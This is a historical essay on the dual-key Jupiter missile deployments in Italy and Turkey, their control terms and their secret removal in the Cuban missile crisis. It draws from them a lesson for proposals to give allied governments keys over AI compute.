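# The removal of Jupiter missiles from Turkey and Italy, and what it implies for allied keys over AI compute

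## What the Jupiter missiles were and who controlled them, 1957 to 1961

The Jupiter was a liquid-fuelled American nuclear missile of intermediate range. Between 1960 and 1962 the United States placed thirty Jupiters in Italy and fifteen in Turkey under a dual-key arrangement, which required both Washington and the host country to consent to a launch. In October 1962, to end the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the missiles in Turkey, and by the end of April 1963 the United States had taken down all forty-five. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, only a handful of people knew of the promise at the time, and the NATO allies were not told. The case bears on recent proposals to give allied governments keys over AI compute, the specialised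 chips and data centres used to train and run large AI models. Such a key would give an ally the technical power to permit or stop the use of another country's machines. Italy and Turkey had a similar power over the Jupiters, but it did not let them keep the missiles once the United States had decided to remove them.

### Why NATO wanted the missiles and most allies did not

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The United States had no comparable rocket in service. Its missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles were nearly ready, but they could reach the Soviet Union only from allied territory.

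The Eisenhower administration also wanted to reassure its European allies. Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes a fear in Washington of a "confidence" or "deterrence" gap, and treats the offer of missiles as a way to strengthen NATO psychologically as well as militarily. Britain had already accepted sixty Thors, the Air Force's rival to the Jupiter, in a deal meant partly to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956. Another motive, according to Criss (1997) in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey*, was to discourage allies from building their own weapons by providing American ones within NATO.

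In December 1957, NATO's heads of government jointly decided to stock nuclear warheads in Europe and to put intermediate-range missiles at the disposal of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) (NATO, *Final Communiqué*, 1957). SACEUR is NATO's senior military commander and always an American officer. The heads of government left the practical arrangements to the states directly concerned, so the host countries would settle their terms with Washington privately, one at a time.

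Most of the allies then declined. Bernstein attributes this to fear of antagonising the Soviet Union and, in many countries, of stirring up opposition at home. Seydi (2010), in *Turkish American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that General Lauris Norstad, then NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, and some State Department officials expected a strong Soviet reaction to missiles so close to the border, and that Turkey became a leading candidate only after other countries, especially France, had refused. Greece wavered. Criss writes that President Dwight Eisenhower also had doubts in 1959, when he compared the plan to an imaginary Soviet deployment in Mexico and wondered whether the West was being unduly provocative.

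Italy accepted the missiles to raise its standing in NATO. Nuti (2011), in *Italy's Nuclear Choices*, shows from Foreign Ministry papers that Italian diplomats expected the states with access to nuclear weapons to make the alliance's important decisions, and wanted Italy to be among them. One ambassador called the missiles "the strongest political card Italy has in its hands today". Italy's representative at NATO, Alessandrini, argued in November 1958 that hosting the warheads brought Italy closer to the nuclear club than France was. Alessandrini also saw that the missiles could lose their political value, because American interest in Italian bases was bound to decrease once the United States had intercontinental missiles, and by then Moscow and Washington might be negotiating directly.

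Turkey's motives were partly the same and partly financial. Criss describes a government that had seen a coup bring down a friendly regime in Iraq in 1958, believed the Soviet threat was real, and was nearly broke. The annual balance-of-payments deficit was about $350 million, and foreign aid in 1958 came to $359 million, $234 million of it from the United States. Having let the Americans spend $100 million on a missile squadron, Turkey could reasonably expect them to stay engaged. A Turkish newspaper had warned in January 1958 that American interest in Turkey's welfare might disappear if Washington and Moscow came to terms. People in the Italian and Turkish capitals were therefore already thinking about the possibility of a superpower deal that would leave them exposed, and the missiles were partly a way to guard against it.

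Some Turkish officers had doubts. Admiral Sezai Orkunt, who served in the defence attaché's office in Washington, told Criss that he and his colleagues had sent home many reports on the missiles' strategic and political liabilities. When Orkunt later became director of intelligence, he looked for those reports and found none. The Turkish military's codename for the project was "İbrahim II", although the only Sultan İbrahim was reputed to be a lunatic.

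### The missile and its sites

Chrysler built the Jupiter to a US Army design. It stood about 60 feet tall, weighed some 50 tonnes and carried a 1.44-megaton warhead, roughly a hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. With a range of 1,500 to 1,700 miles, it could reach Moscow from southern Italy or western Turkey.

The Jupiter's engine burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. Liquid oxygen boils away, so crews had to fuel the missile shortly before firing. The official standard was a launch within fifteen minutes of the order. Bernstein writes of hours, but he may be describing a missile that was not already on alert. The Army had meant to move the Jupiter about by road so that an enemy would not know where to aim. The Air Force, which took the missile over, decided in November 1958 to fire it from fixed emplacements instead. The Jupiters therefore stood upright in the open, with metal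 panels around the base to shelter the crews from the weather. Bernstein notes that the missiles' skin was so thin that a sniper's bullet could disable one.

The Jupiters were useful mainly for a first strike. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for the US Congress, reasoned in February 1961 that unless NATO struck first, the Soviet Union could be expected to destroy the Jupiter bases in its opening attack. Bernstein judges that the missiles would draw an attack rather than deter one. Under the dual key, two governments would therefore have had to agree on a launch very quickly, and probably before any Soviet missile had landed.

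| | Italy | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between governments | 26 March 1959 | 28 October 1959 |
| Technical agreement | 10 August 1959 | 1 June 1960 |
| Missiles | 30, in two squadrons | 15, in one squadron |
| Launch sites | ten, around Gioia del Colle in the south-east | five, near Izmir |
| Ready | July 1960 to June 1961 | spring or summer 1962 |
| First missile crews | Italian Air Force | US Air Force |

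The handover dates for Italy are firm. The US Army's *History* of the programme lists the day the Italian Air Force took over each of the ten positions, which had three emplacements each. The first handover was on 11 July 1960 and the last was on 20 June 1961, ten days early. Accounts differ on when the missiles in Turkey became operational. According to the National Security Archive, the squadron at Çiğli air base was in operation in March 1962. The Army's *History* records every position as ready and manned by April, and Bernstein gives "about July".

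### How a launch would have worked

The host country owned the Jupiter missiles, which the United States provided as military aid, but the United States owned the nuclear warheads and kept them in the custody of its own forces, as American law required. Soldiers from both countries were to staff the sites. In Bernstein's account of the Turkish terms, a launch required the approval of both the American and Turkish governments and an order from NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR).

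SACEUR's role added little to the other two controls on the missiles. Norstad was an American general who also commanded the American forces in Europe, so his order was no check on Washington. The role did tie the missiles to NATO's war plans, which suited hosts who preferred to present the deployment as alliance business. Italy's prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, told Eisenhower in 1958 that the deployment was best handled as military routine.

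In April 1959 a committee of Italy's Chamber of Deputies debated the missiles for five days and the Senate for three. The Socialists and Communists pressed the government on who would decide to fire. The government answered, as quoted in De Andreis's *The Nuclear Debate in Italy*, that the installations would be under the exclusive control of the national authorities and that Italian consent would "in any case" be necessary for their use. The claim of exclusive control was true of the bases and missiles but left out the warheads, which the Americans held. The consent requirement referred to the dual key. When the opposition asked for the text of the agreement, the government refused, citing technical reasons and the national interest.

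American officials knew that a written right of consent was different from a physical means of enforcing it. In 1961 Italy wanted a written say in the use of all the American nuclear weapons that the two countries planned to store on its soil. Paragraph 8 of a memorandum on the Jupiters already contained such a formula for those missiles, but the State Department (1961) told its embassy in Rome not to offer that wording again. The department warned that if Washington wrote such understandings into its stockpile agreements, allies could easily ask next for "physical operational control procedures" to make them effective, which might slow NATO's forces in an emergency. But a telegram from Ambassador Reinhardt in Rome shows that by September Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, was willing to accept a "consent for use" agreement. Italy obtained one on 13 January 1962, under which the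 two governments would decide on the use of the weapons only in agreement with each other.

Hardware probably did enforce the consent requirement at the Italian Jupiter sites. The National Security Archive refers to a two-key system there, in which neither country's personnel could launch alone. The arrangement in Turkey is less clear. Criss states that the Turkish military would not be operating on a double-key basis, and under the technical agreement of June 1960 American airmen were to man the missiles at first. Norstad had told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in February 1959 that if people worried about Turkish misuse, the United States could "drag out indefinitely" arrangements that kept its own personnel present. If Americans both guarded the warheads and ran the launch positions, Turkey's veto during that period depended on an American promise to ask first. Bernstein describes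 the sites as jointly manned, which may fit the plan better than the early months.

Nearly all the worry in the American documents is about a host country firing the missiles without permission. Henry Owen, of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, wrote in 1959 that the deployment would give Turkey a more or less indefinite power to start a general war "in haste or error". In 1961 Under Secretary of State Chester Bowles asked the Pentagon to ensure that the Turks could not use the missiles without American cooperation. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that the Pentagon was putting into effect the best feasible methods of control. American engineers and lawyers gave much less attention to the controls that protected the host against the United States than to those that restrained the host.

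### The published notes and the secret terms

The published agreement with Turkey, *Introduction of Modern Weapons into NATO Defense Forces* (1959), consists of two short letters. On 18 September 1959 the American ambassador in Ankara, Fletcher Warren, wrote to the foreign minister, Fatin Rüştü Zorlu. Warren recalled NATO's decision of December 1957, noted that the heads of government had left the arrangements to the states concerned, and proposed that Turkey and the United States "agree on the details of arrangements" to carry out the decision. On 28 October Zorlu repeated the text of the letter in his reply and added that his government agreed. The agreement does not contain the words "Jupiter", "missile" or "warhead", and it has no provisions on the number of weapons, their site, the launch procedure, or how long the arrangement would last and how it could be ended.

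The agreement legally came into being with Turkey's reply on 28 October, under the terms of the exchange. Historians give other dates. Seydi gives 25 October, another page of the Army's *History* gives 23 October, and the State Department's editors say it was signed without publicity on 20 September.

Other documents must have existed besides these letters. In mid-September, Secretary of State Christian Herter reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower* that Turkey had accepted the American draft, apparently without change. Herter wrote of "draft texts" and of "agreements" in the plural, and the editors who later published the memorandum could not find a copy of the draft. Criss found that Washington meant to keep the notes secret because they contained operational details. Warren's letter contains none, so those details must be in another document. No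 public text is known of that document or of the June 1960 technical agreement. Any written terms on launch procedure, duration or withdrawal would be in one of those two.

On 10 September Washington authorised its embassy to open talks, and by the 15th the embassy reported that Turkey had accepted the American draft in full. This speed suggests that Turkey did not bargain for protection against being abandoned, and that if the secret text does give it a say over withdrawal, American drafters included that without being asked.

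More is known about the Italian terms because Italy bargained over them. The agreement of 26 March 1959 covered two squadrons and gave Italy ownership of the missiles, according to an editors' note to a paper by the diplomat Livingston Merchant, *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Merchant)*. Part of that note is still classified. According to the Army's *History*, the Italians then objected that the agreement lacked detail and held out for a technical agreement, which they got in August. They also got the United States to pay a large part of the cost. Over the next three years they pressed for a say in the use of the weapons stored in Italy and for regular information on how many there would be. Nothing in the available record shows them asking what would happen if the Americans wanted to leave.

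### Use and removal

Each host had a veto on use, meaning that it could, at least on paper, stop a jointly held weapon from being fired. No known clause gave either host a veto on removal, which would have let it stop its partner from withdrawing the weapon or ending the arrangement.

The closest thing to a removal clause is in the Italian papers of January 1962, which the American Embassy in Rome sent home under the title *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962). These papers covered nuclear stockpiles in general, and the Jupiters had their own agreement, so they are better evidence of how the two governments thought about the matter than of the missile terms. Both governments had to agree to any use of the weapons, but the wording on movement is looser. American forces would carry weapons out of Italy for "redistribution" within the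 European theatre "as determined by SACEUR". Another article had SACEUR choose the location of the stocks in agreement with the Italian and American military authorities. It reads more naturally as giving Italy a say in where the depots went than in whether weapons could be removed, though an Italian lawyer might have tried to argue the latter.

The United States routinely planned for an emergency withdrawal of its nuclear weapons from Turkey, even before the first Jupiter arrived there. After the military coup of May 1960, staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy claimed that Norstad had twice almost ordered the evacuation of every American nuclear weapon in the country. Norstad denied it, but his denial confirmed that the plans existed. He said the committee had been told only that officers had reviewed the "routinely prepared contingency plans for such an evacuation".

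Italy and Turkey owned the missiles and had paid part of the cost of the sites. American officials who considered a withdrawal after the Cuban crisis reminded one another of both facts, and also that Washington had assured Italy it would maintain enough warheads to support the missiles. That assurance was a kind of promise to stay, and Italy could have complained loudly if the United States had broken it, but Italy had no veto. The missiles had no military use without their warheads, which the United States owned and American soldiers held. Either side could block a launch by withholding its part. Washington could also end the arrangement by withholding the warheads permanently, and the hosts had no comparable way to make it stay.

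The obstacles to withdrawal that American officials saw in 1959 were political. Owen warned that the missiles, once deployed, would be a standing commitment that "could not easily be recalled" if an irresponsible government came to power in Ankara. Eisenhower had second thoughts that year about bases on NATO's flanks. Under Secretary of State Douglas Dillon answered that backing down, seemingly under threat from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would be very serious, and that treating Greece and Turkey differently from other allies would cause great difficulty, "especially with Turkey".

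## Why Kennedy kept the missiles before the crisis, 1961 to October 1962

When Kennedy took office in January 1961, the Italians were already taking over their Jupiter sites, but construction in Turkey had not begun, so he could still have cancelled the Turkish squadron. Many of the officials who dealt with the Jupiter thought it had little military value. *Reconsidering the Missile Crisis* (Bernstein, 1992) describes a meeting that Eisenhower held a week before leaving office. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates called the deployments "more symbolic than useful", but was wary of going back on agreements.

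The United States was also deploying better missiles. Bernstein estimates that in early 1962 it had more than 100 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had about a dozen. A single Polaris submarine carried sixteen missiles, one more than the whole Turkish squadron, and the Soviet Union could not easily find it. In February 1961 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy urged the administration not to start building in Turkey and to send a Polaris submarine instead, with an American crew and under American control. The committee was proposing substitution, which means replacing a jointly controlled capability with one that the leading state can use without its partner's consent.

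Other officials thought the missiles provocative. The Soviet government had formally protested to Turkey about the bases on 3 February. In mid-April Chester Bowles, the under secretary of state, drafted a long letter warning Kennedy against a "double standard", under which Americans reacted angrily to any rumour of a Soviet missile base in Cuba while installing their own in Turkey. Bowles was out of favour for letting the press know that he had opposed the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, and he never sent the letter.

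### The review of spring 1961

On 29 March 1961 the National Security Council discussed the recommendations of a NATO task force under Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. The task force wanted to commit Polaris submarines to NATO in place of the Turkish Jupiters. Kennedy asked the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA to review the deployment and advise him. The request went out on 6 April as National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 35, a presidential directive.

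Two weeks later the department cabled a plan to its embassies in London and Rome. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1961), officials doubted the value of spending Turkish and American money on a first-generation missile so late. They also disliked putting a first-strike weapon on the Soviet border. They repeated the old worry that Turkey might fire the missiles by mistake, and added that the Soviet Union, fearing the same thing, might destroy them first in a grave crisis.

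Secretary of State Dean Rusk was going to Ankara at the end of April for a meeting of the Central Treaty Organization, a Middle Eastern defence pact, and the plan was to prepare an approach to the Turks there. The Americans would present removing the Jupiters as a technical matter, citing Polaris's faster-than-expected progress and a $1.6 billion ceiling on military aid for the next fiscal year, which meant cuts for everyone. Turkey could have more aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles, patrol boats and trucks if it gave up the Jupiters, but the rest of its aid would shrink substantially if it kept them. The two governments would then go to NATO together and call the decision a military adjustment. The State Department also asked its embassies whether Italy might accept a similar substitution, partly because that could make it easier for Turkey to agree.

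Turkey's foreign minister, Selim Sarper, rejected the idea. According to Seydi, Sarper told Rusk that the government had just spent a great deal of money on the missiles, and that the Turkish public would hardly understand their removal unless another system that improved Turkey's security replaced them. Construction had not begun in February, so Sarper may have meant money that Turkey had set aside. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, remembered that he and Rusk told Sarper in May that the Jupiters were obsolete, and that Sarper was outraged. Nitze may have been recalling a second attempt, or the same conversation with the wrong date.

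Polaris did not appeal to the Turks because nobody in Turkey could see a submarine and the Turkish government would have no part in controlling it. Their reasons had little to do with its accuracy or its chances of surviving an attack. The Jupiters stood on Turkish soil, and Turkey had a veto on their use, at least on paper. Turkish officials said more than once that missiles based in Turkey were firm proof of the American commitment and that submarines cruising the Mediterranean were not. Seydi adds that the Turkish military saw the installations as a way of getting more American aid. On 6 June Sarper told the American ambassador, Raymond Hare, that many senior officers thought the United States had given too little.

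Kennedy had meanwhile met Khrushchev in Vienna on 3 and 4 June. The meeting went badly, and Khrushchev renewed his threat to end the Western powers' rights in Berlin. On 22 June George McGhee of the State Department, who probably chaired the review, sent its conclusion to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. In the memorandum, which Bernstein quotes, McGhee advised against cancelling the deployment, mainly because a cancellation after Khrushchev's hard line in Vienna "might seem a weakness". He also reported that the Turks had objected strongly and that Norstad had stressed the missiles' military importance. McGhee thought Norstad's support for the missiles made it unlikely that anyone could talk the Turkish military out of them.

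Historians weigh these reasons slightly differently. The National Security Archive treats Turkish opposition and the uncertainty after Vienna as decisive. Nash (1997), in *The Other Missiles of October*, puts American credibility first, with Vienna and Berlin as background and relations with Turkey as a related concern. The order of events suggests that both Turkish opposition and the Vienna summit mattered. Sarper's refusal in the spring stalled the plan but left the question open, and McGhee's recommendation came less than three weeks after the summit. Washington also had reason to avoid a quarrel with Ankara at the time. Seydi describes Soviet offers of economic aid to the military government that had taken power in 1960, and an American fear that some of its members wanted to accept.

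Bernstein suspects that Kennedy tilted the review from the start by letting the State Department chair it, since the department was likely to side with Turkey. The April telegram makes this less convincing. McGhee drafted it with Henry Owen, who had opposed the Turkish deployment since 1959, and at the time they were looking for a way out of it. McGhee's advice changed after the Turks refused and the summit went badly.

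McNamara later told Congress another reason for keeping the missiles, which was that cancelling them without simultaneously replacing them with a more modern system would have meant a psychological loss to the West. The Navy had no Polaris submarine to spare in mid-1961, so Kennedy could have offered Turkey only a promise. The deployment went ahead, probably that autumn. Nash calls the decision a "careless, timid drift" with existing policy, which seems fair on the military merits. But Kennedy did have the alternative examined, and dropped it when it looked politically damaging.

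### Locks on the weapons

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had toured NATO's nuclear sites late in 1960 and returned alarmed. Their staff told the State Department that the leaders of an army coup might seize a badly protected weapon and threaten rivals with it, and that this was a real danger in Turkey. They also reported that a Turkish general at a cocktail party had complained about NATO being a defensive alliance and said it ought to launch a pre-emptive war.

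In a transcript published by the National Security Archive, the committee traces its interest in a technical remedy to 1960, when it had two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, look into a "permissive link". Its report to the president after the tour recommended such electronic devices. The device became known as the Permissive Action Link (PAL), a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Soldiers guarding a weapon do not need to know the code, so a host country's troops could overpower the American guards and still be unable to fire it.

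Kennedy took up the Turkish deployment and the security of the warheads on the same day. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* has three directives dated 6 April 1961: number 35 on the missiles for Turkey, number 36 on protecting nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use, and number 37 on how the supreme commander would order their use. But the warhead locks were not ready when the Jupiters went to Turkey. That summer, McNamara assured Bowles that the existing controls were the best feasible. He added, according to Meyer (1961) in *Control Mechanisms for IRBM's in Turkey*, that a committee would study how to improve them as the technology advanced.

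Kennedy and Bundy were worried enough to halt the dispersal of nuclear weapons to the European allies until there were plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy approved the locks on 6 June 1962, after the Turkish squadron had begun operating. In NSAM 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), he committed the government to buying suitable locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces, and accepted that the Atomic Energy Commission would need extra money. The work took time, and the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) came only on 22 March 1963, ten days before the US Air Force began dismantling the Jupiters.

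During the crisis Kennedy therefore still relied on orders. On 20 October 1962 he told Nitze to have the Joint Chiefs instruct the Americans at the Turkish bases not to fire without his personal authorisation, even if the Soviet Union attacked them. The History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* reports that Kennedy asked Nitze two days later whether he had done it. The order and the locks strengthened the American veto on use, but they gave Italy and Turkey no stronger means of stopping an American launch and no means of stopping a withdrawal.

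### Did Kennedy order the missiles out?

By 1962 newspapers were discussing a possible withdrawal. Seydi cites a report in the British *Daily Sketch* that the United States would withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey and Italy after 1 November because it now had enough Polaris submarines. The Turkish weekly *Yön* concluded that Western aid to Turkey would probably shrink as well, and said the foreign ministry did not want to believe any of it.

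Kennedy seems to have raised the idea of removing the missiles several times inside the government. Much of the evidence comes from Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's head of intelligence. In Hilsman's account, Rusk found at a NATO meeting in May that the Turks still objected, mainly on political grounds. Over the summer Kennedy raised it again with George Ball, by then under secretary of state, and rejected the department's case for further delay. Bernstein found no sign that anyone offered Turkey a Polaris submarine that spring.

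The firmest documentary evidence is NSAM 181, which Bundy issued on 23 August 1962 in response to new Soviet activity in Cuba. Its first item is the question "What action can be taken to get Jupiter missiles out of Turkey?" Under other items, officials were to study a public warning against nuclear forces in Cuba and ways to destroy any that appeared there. Bernstein thinks the White House probably feared the Soviet Union would cite the Jupiters to justify a build-up in Cuba, since almost none of Kennedy's advisers yet expected missiles there.

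The directive gave the Jupiter question to the Defense Department, which cared less than the State Department about Turkish feelings. As far as Bernstein could discover, the Pentagon achieved nothing in the next seven weeks. Kennedy was to review progress at a meeting about nine days after the directive, but Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, did not recall anyone discussing the Jupiters there. On 10 October a National Security Council staff member finished a paper on how to answer people who equated the Jupiters with Soviet missiles in Cuba. The government was preparing to defend the deployment in public less than a week before Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles.

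After the crisis, a stronger version of these events took hold. In *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote that the president had ordered the missiles removed some time before the crisis. Two White House aides, Kenneth O'Donnell and David Powers, wrote in 1972 that he had given the order five times. In these accounts, the president was shocked to learn during the crisis that the Jupiters were still in Turkey. The political scientist Graham Allison accepted the story in *Essence of Decision* (1971) and used it to illustrate how a bureaucracy can thwart a president.

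The documents do not support this. NSAM 181 is phrased as a question about what could be done, which would be an odd way to enforce an order that officials were already ignoring. Bundy told Bernstein in 1979 that Kennedy ordered the withdrawal only after the crisis, and Ball also doubted that there had been an earlier order. On the first day of the crisis Kennedy had to ask how many missiles were in Turkey. Later that day, when an adviser reminded him that the United States had put them there, he answered that this had been "five years ago", although his own administration had done it within the past year. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between Nitze and Ball, October 26*, Nitze said only that "we wanted to get rid of it before". Kennedy gave his instruction about firing the Jupiters to a named official and checked on it within two days, but there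 is no similar record of an order to remove them.

The memoirs are weak evidence that Kennedy ordered the missiles withdrawn before the crisis, although a spoken order might have left no record and many files were still closed when Bernstein first wrote. Kennedy's defenders had a reason to favour this version, because removing missiles he had already decided to withdraw did not look like a concession to Khrushchev. Bernstein also suggests an innocent explanation: a president caught unprepared may sincerely remember his wishes as orders, and the aides who hear him complain then repeat his account. He objects that Allison's argument is circular, because the theory of bureaucratic resistance made the memoirs seem credible and the memoirs then served as evidence for the theory.

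In 1992 Bernstein concluded that Kennedy had hoped for a withdrawal but never ordered one before the crisis ended. Seydi, who is closer to the older account, writes that Kennedy was ready to offend Turkey in August 1962 but that Turkish and State Department objections blocked his directive. Even so, Seydi accepts that the directive did not mean immediate dismantling. Both historians think Kennedy wanted the missiles gone but did not insist on their removal.

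Kennedy kept the missiles in large part because Turkey objected to their removal, although no known text obliged the United States to heed the objection. Under the plan of April 1961, Turkey would receive the extra equipment, and the two governments would approach NATO together, only "if Turks agree". American officials treated Turkey almost as if it could veto removal, because they thought a cancellation would damage the alliance and make Kennedy look weak. Turkey had no way to make them keep deferring to it if they came to think that keeping the missiles was more dangerous.

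## The secret bargain of October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy learned of them two days later and met secretly for six days with the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), a group of about a dozen advisers. They considered an air strike and an invasion but settled on a naval blockade, which Kennedy announced on 22 October and called a quarantine. Soviet ships began to turn back, but work on the missile sites continued. On 26 October Khrushchev suggested in a private letter that he might withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That same day a missile fired from Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles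 in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove the Jupiters.

### Early talk of a trade

Kennedy's advisers began to discuss giving up the Jupiters ten days before Khrushchev asked for their removal. On 17 October Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kennedy that world opinion would equate the American missiles in Turkey with the Soviet ones in Cuba, and advised him to make clear that missile bases anywhere were negotiable. Two days later McNamara told the ExComm that the United States would at least have to give up its missile bases in Italy and Turkey, and would probably have to concede more. He gave the same advice the next day, according to Bernstein, who reconstructed the debate from minutes and memoranda.

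On 20 October, after the ExComm had agreed on the blockade, Stevenson proposed that the United States announce with it an offer to withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey and abandon its naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. The others attacked him for it. Robert Kennedy later said they objected to the timing and to the offer of Guantánamo, not to giving up the Turkish bases. Bernstein suspects they also disliked hearing the proposal from Stevenson, whom they thought soft, since McNamara had said much the same without angering anyone.

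The president refused to give up Guantánamo, but according to the minutes he agreed that the United States would at some point have to acknowledge that it was willing to remove its missiles from Turkey and Italy if the Soviet Union raised the matter. On 22 October Robert Kennedy told one of Stevenson's aides that the United States would have to make a deal in the end but should not start with concessions.

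Officials who accepted a trade needed a way to make one without appearing to sell out an ally. W. Averell Harriman, an assistant secretary of state, suggested that the superpowers agree not to station nuclear missiles in any country without nuclear weapons of its own. The agreement would have covered Cuba, Turkey and Italy but not Britain, and both sides could have called it disarmament.

In a memorandum of 26 October, a planning group under Walt Rostow of the State Department proposed that the allies take the first step toward removing the Jupiters (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*). NATO would agree to set up a small seaborne nuclear force with Italian, Turkish, Greek and American members. Washington would then urge the Turkish and Italian governments to state quietly in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, that they intended to phase out the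 missiles.

Both schemes needed more diplomacy than Kennedy had time for. He wanted work on the Cuban sites to stop within days, and he told the ExComm that morning that only an invasion or a trade would get the missiles out. CIA director John McCone objected to any link between the two sets of missiles, because the ones in Cuba were "pointed at our heart".

### What the ambassadors advised

On 24 October Ball cabled Ambassador Hare in Ankara and Thomas Finletter, the American ambassador to NATO, to say that Washington was considering a trade. He asked whether Turkey would accept it if the United States supplied a replacement, such as an American-controlled Polaris submarine or a share in a multinational fleet.

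Hare warned that the Turks would greatly resent a deal that traded away their interests "in order to appease an enemy". He said they took pride in not being a great power's "stooge", as they considered the Cubans to be, and valued the Jupiters for both prestige and military strength. He still went through the possibilities, and reluctantly suggested that the United States might make a secret agreement with the Soviet Union, without Turkey's knowledge, and then dismantle the missiles promptly. Kennedy did nearly this, but the dismantling took months.

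Hare also suggested that the approach to the Turks might be easier if Italy agreed to dismantle its Jupiters and Washington could point to Britain's decision to scrap its Thors. His suggestion appears in Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), a reprint of research that Nuti co-edited for the National Security Archive.

The news from Rome was better. Bundy compared the messages from Hare and from Frederick Reinhardt, the ambassador in Italy, and told the ExComm that the two situations were as different as "night and day". Italian officials were already open to exchanging the Jupiters for something more modern. The military and the diplomats hoped for Polaris missiles, to go in four launch tubes that the Italian navy had built into a cruiser, the *Garibaldi*.

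Finletter feared for the alliance as a whole. He wrote that a "horse trade" could become the pattern for handling Soviet incursions elsewhere, and that other members would wonder whether Washington would ask them to give something up next time. On 27 October Bundy similarly warned the ExComm about the reaction in NATO.

The allies were divided over a public trade. Bernstein's survey of their attitudes suggests that it would have upset the West German, British and Dutch governments, while the Canadians, Belgians, Greeks, Norwegians, Danes and probably the Italians would have welcomed it. The Belgian ambassador to NATO privately recommended the same exchange on 25 October. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, later wrote that he would have opposed giving up the Jupiters, but even he offered Kennedy a temporary stand-down of the Thor missiles in England to help Khrushchev save face. Kennedy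 worried that this might lead the Soviets to ask for the same in Turkey and Italy. Some of the evidence on the smaller countries is thin, consisting of a remark to a reporter or an American analyst's guess. Still, it suggests that the ExComm's belief that a trade would horrify NATO was more accurate for West Germany and Turkey than for Norway or Greece.

### 27 October

The ExComm met at ten on Saturday morning and was already discussing the Jupiters when Khrushchev's new message began to arrive. Nitze had just said that withdrawal would be anathema to the Turks, and that the Soviets would next demand the removal of nuclear weapons from all of NATO. Ball thought the Italians would be easier to persuade. Kennedy then read out the first part of the message.

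Khrushchev offered to remove from Cuba the weapons that the Americans considered offensive if the United States removed "its analogous means from Turkey". The Soviet Union would promise not to invade Turkey, and the United States not to invade Cuba. United Nations inspectors would check both withdrawals, and Khrushchev noted that they would need the Cuban and Turkish governments' permission to enter. He wanted the work done in two or three weeks, or a month at most. He complained about the missiles in Britain and Italy too, but he did not ask for their removal.

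This public message asked for more than Khrushchev's private letter of the night before. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* begin with the members confused about which of the two was the real offer. Bundy wanted to answer the private letter and set the public one aside. Kennedy doubted this would work. In a taped exchange that the History News Network quotes, he said the United States would be in an "insupportable position", because it had tried to get the missiles out the year before, and because to any rational person "it will look like a very fair trade". Nitze disagreed, and someone in the background muttered "No, no, no".

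Turkey's consent came up repeatedly that morning. Kennedy recalled that he had asked some days earlier for a study of withdrawal. Ball replied that the State Department had decided not to raise the matter with the Turks, for fear of a disastrous reaction. McNamara reminded the others that Turkey owned the missiles. Kennedy answered that the United States could not propose to withdraw them, "but the Turks could offer to do so", and that someone should explain to the Turks how much danger they would be in over the next week. He conceded that Khrushchev had spoiled the chance of a private talk by making his demand public. Before the meeting ended, the group learned that the Turkish government had called the Soviet proposal inconceivable.

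Meanwhile, other officials were arguing against a trade. A subcommittee on Berlin and NATO, meeting at eleven, wanted to rule out the idea as quickly as possible and send an envoy to calm the Turks. In New York at 11:45, Stevenson and three colleagues told U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, that the base in Turkey served the defence of all Europe and that negotiating its removal with every NATO member would take a long time. Stevenson had himself proposed giving up the Turkish missiles a week earlier. He now told Thant that he was speaking informally and had no firm instructions.

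The ExComm met again at four, for about three hours. Kennedy complained that the NATO countries did not realise the choice might be between invading Cuba and taking the missiles out of Turkey. He suggested speaking to the Turks at once and then to the North Atlantic Council, but later agreed not to convene it. He also looked at a draft message meant to persuade the Turks to propose a withdrawal themselves.

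News then arrived that the U-2's pilot was dead. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that the Chiefs wanted a major air strike on Monday and an invasion a week later, unless the Soviets disabled the missiles at once. McNamara thought that an invasion had become almost inevitable and that the Soviet Union might respond by attacking Turkey. He said NATO's minimum response would then be to attack the Soviet Black Sea fleet.

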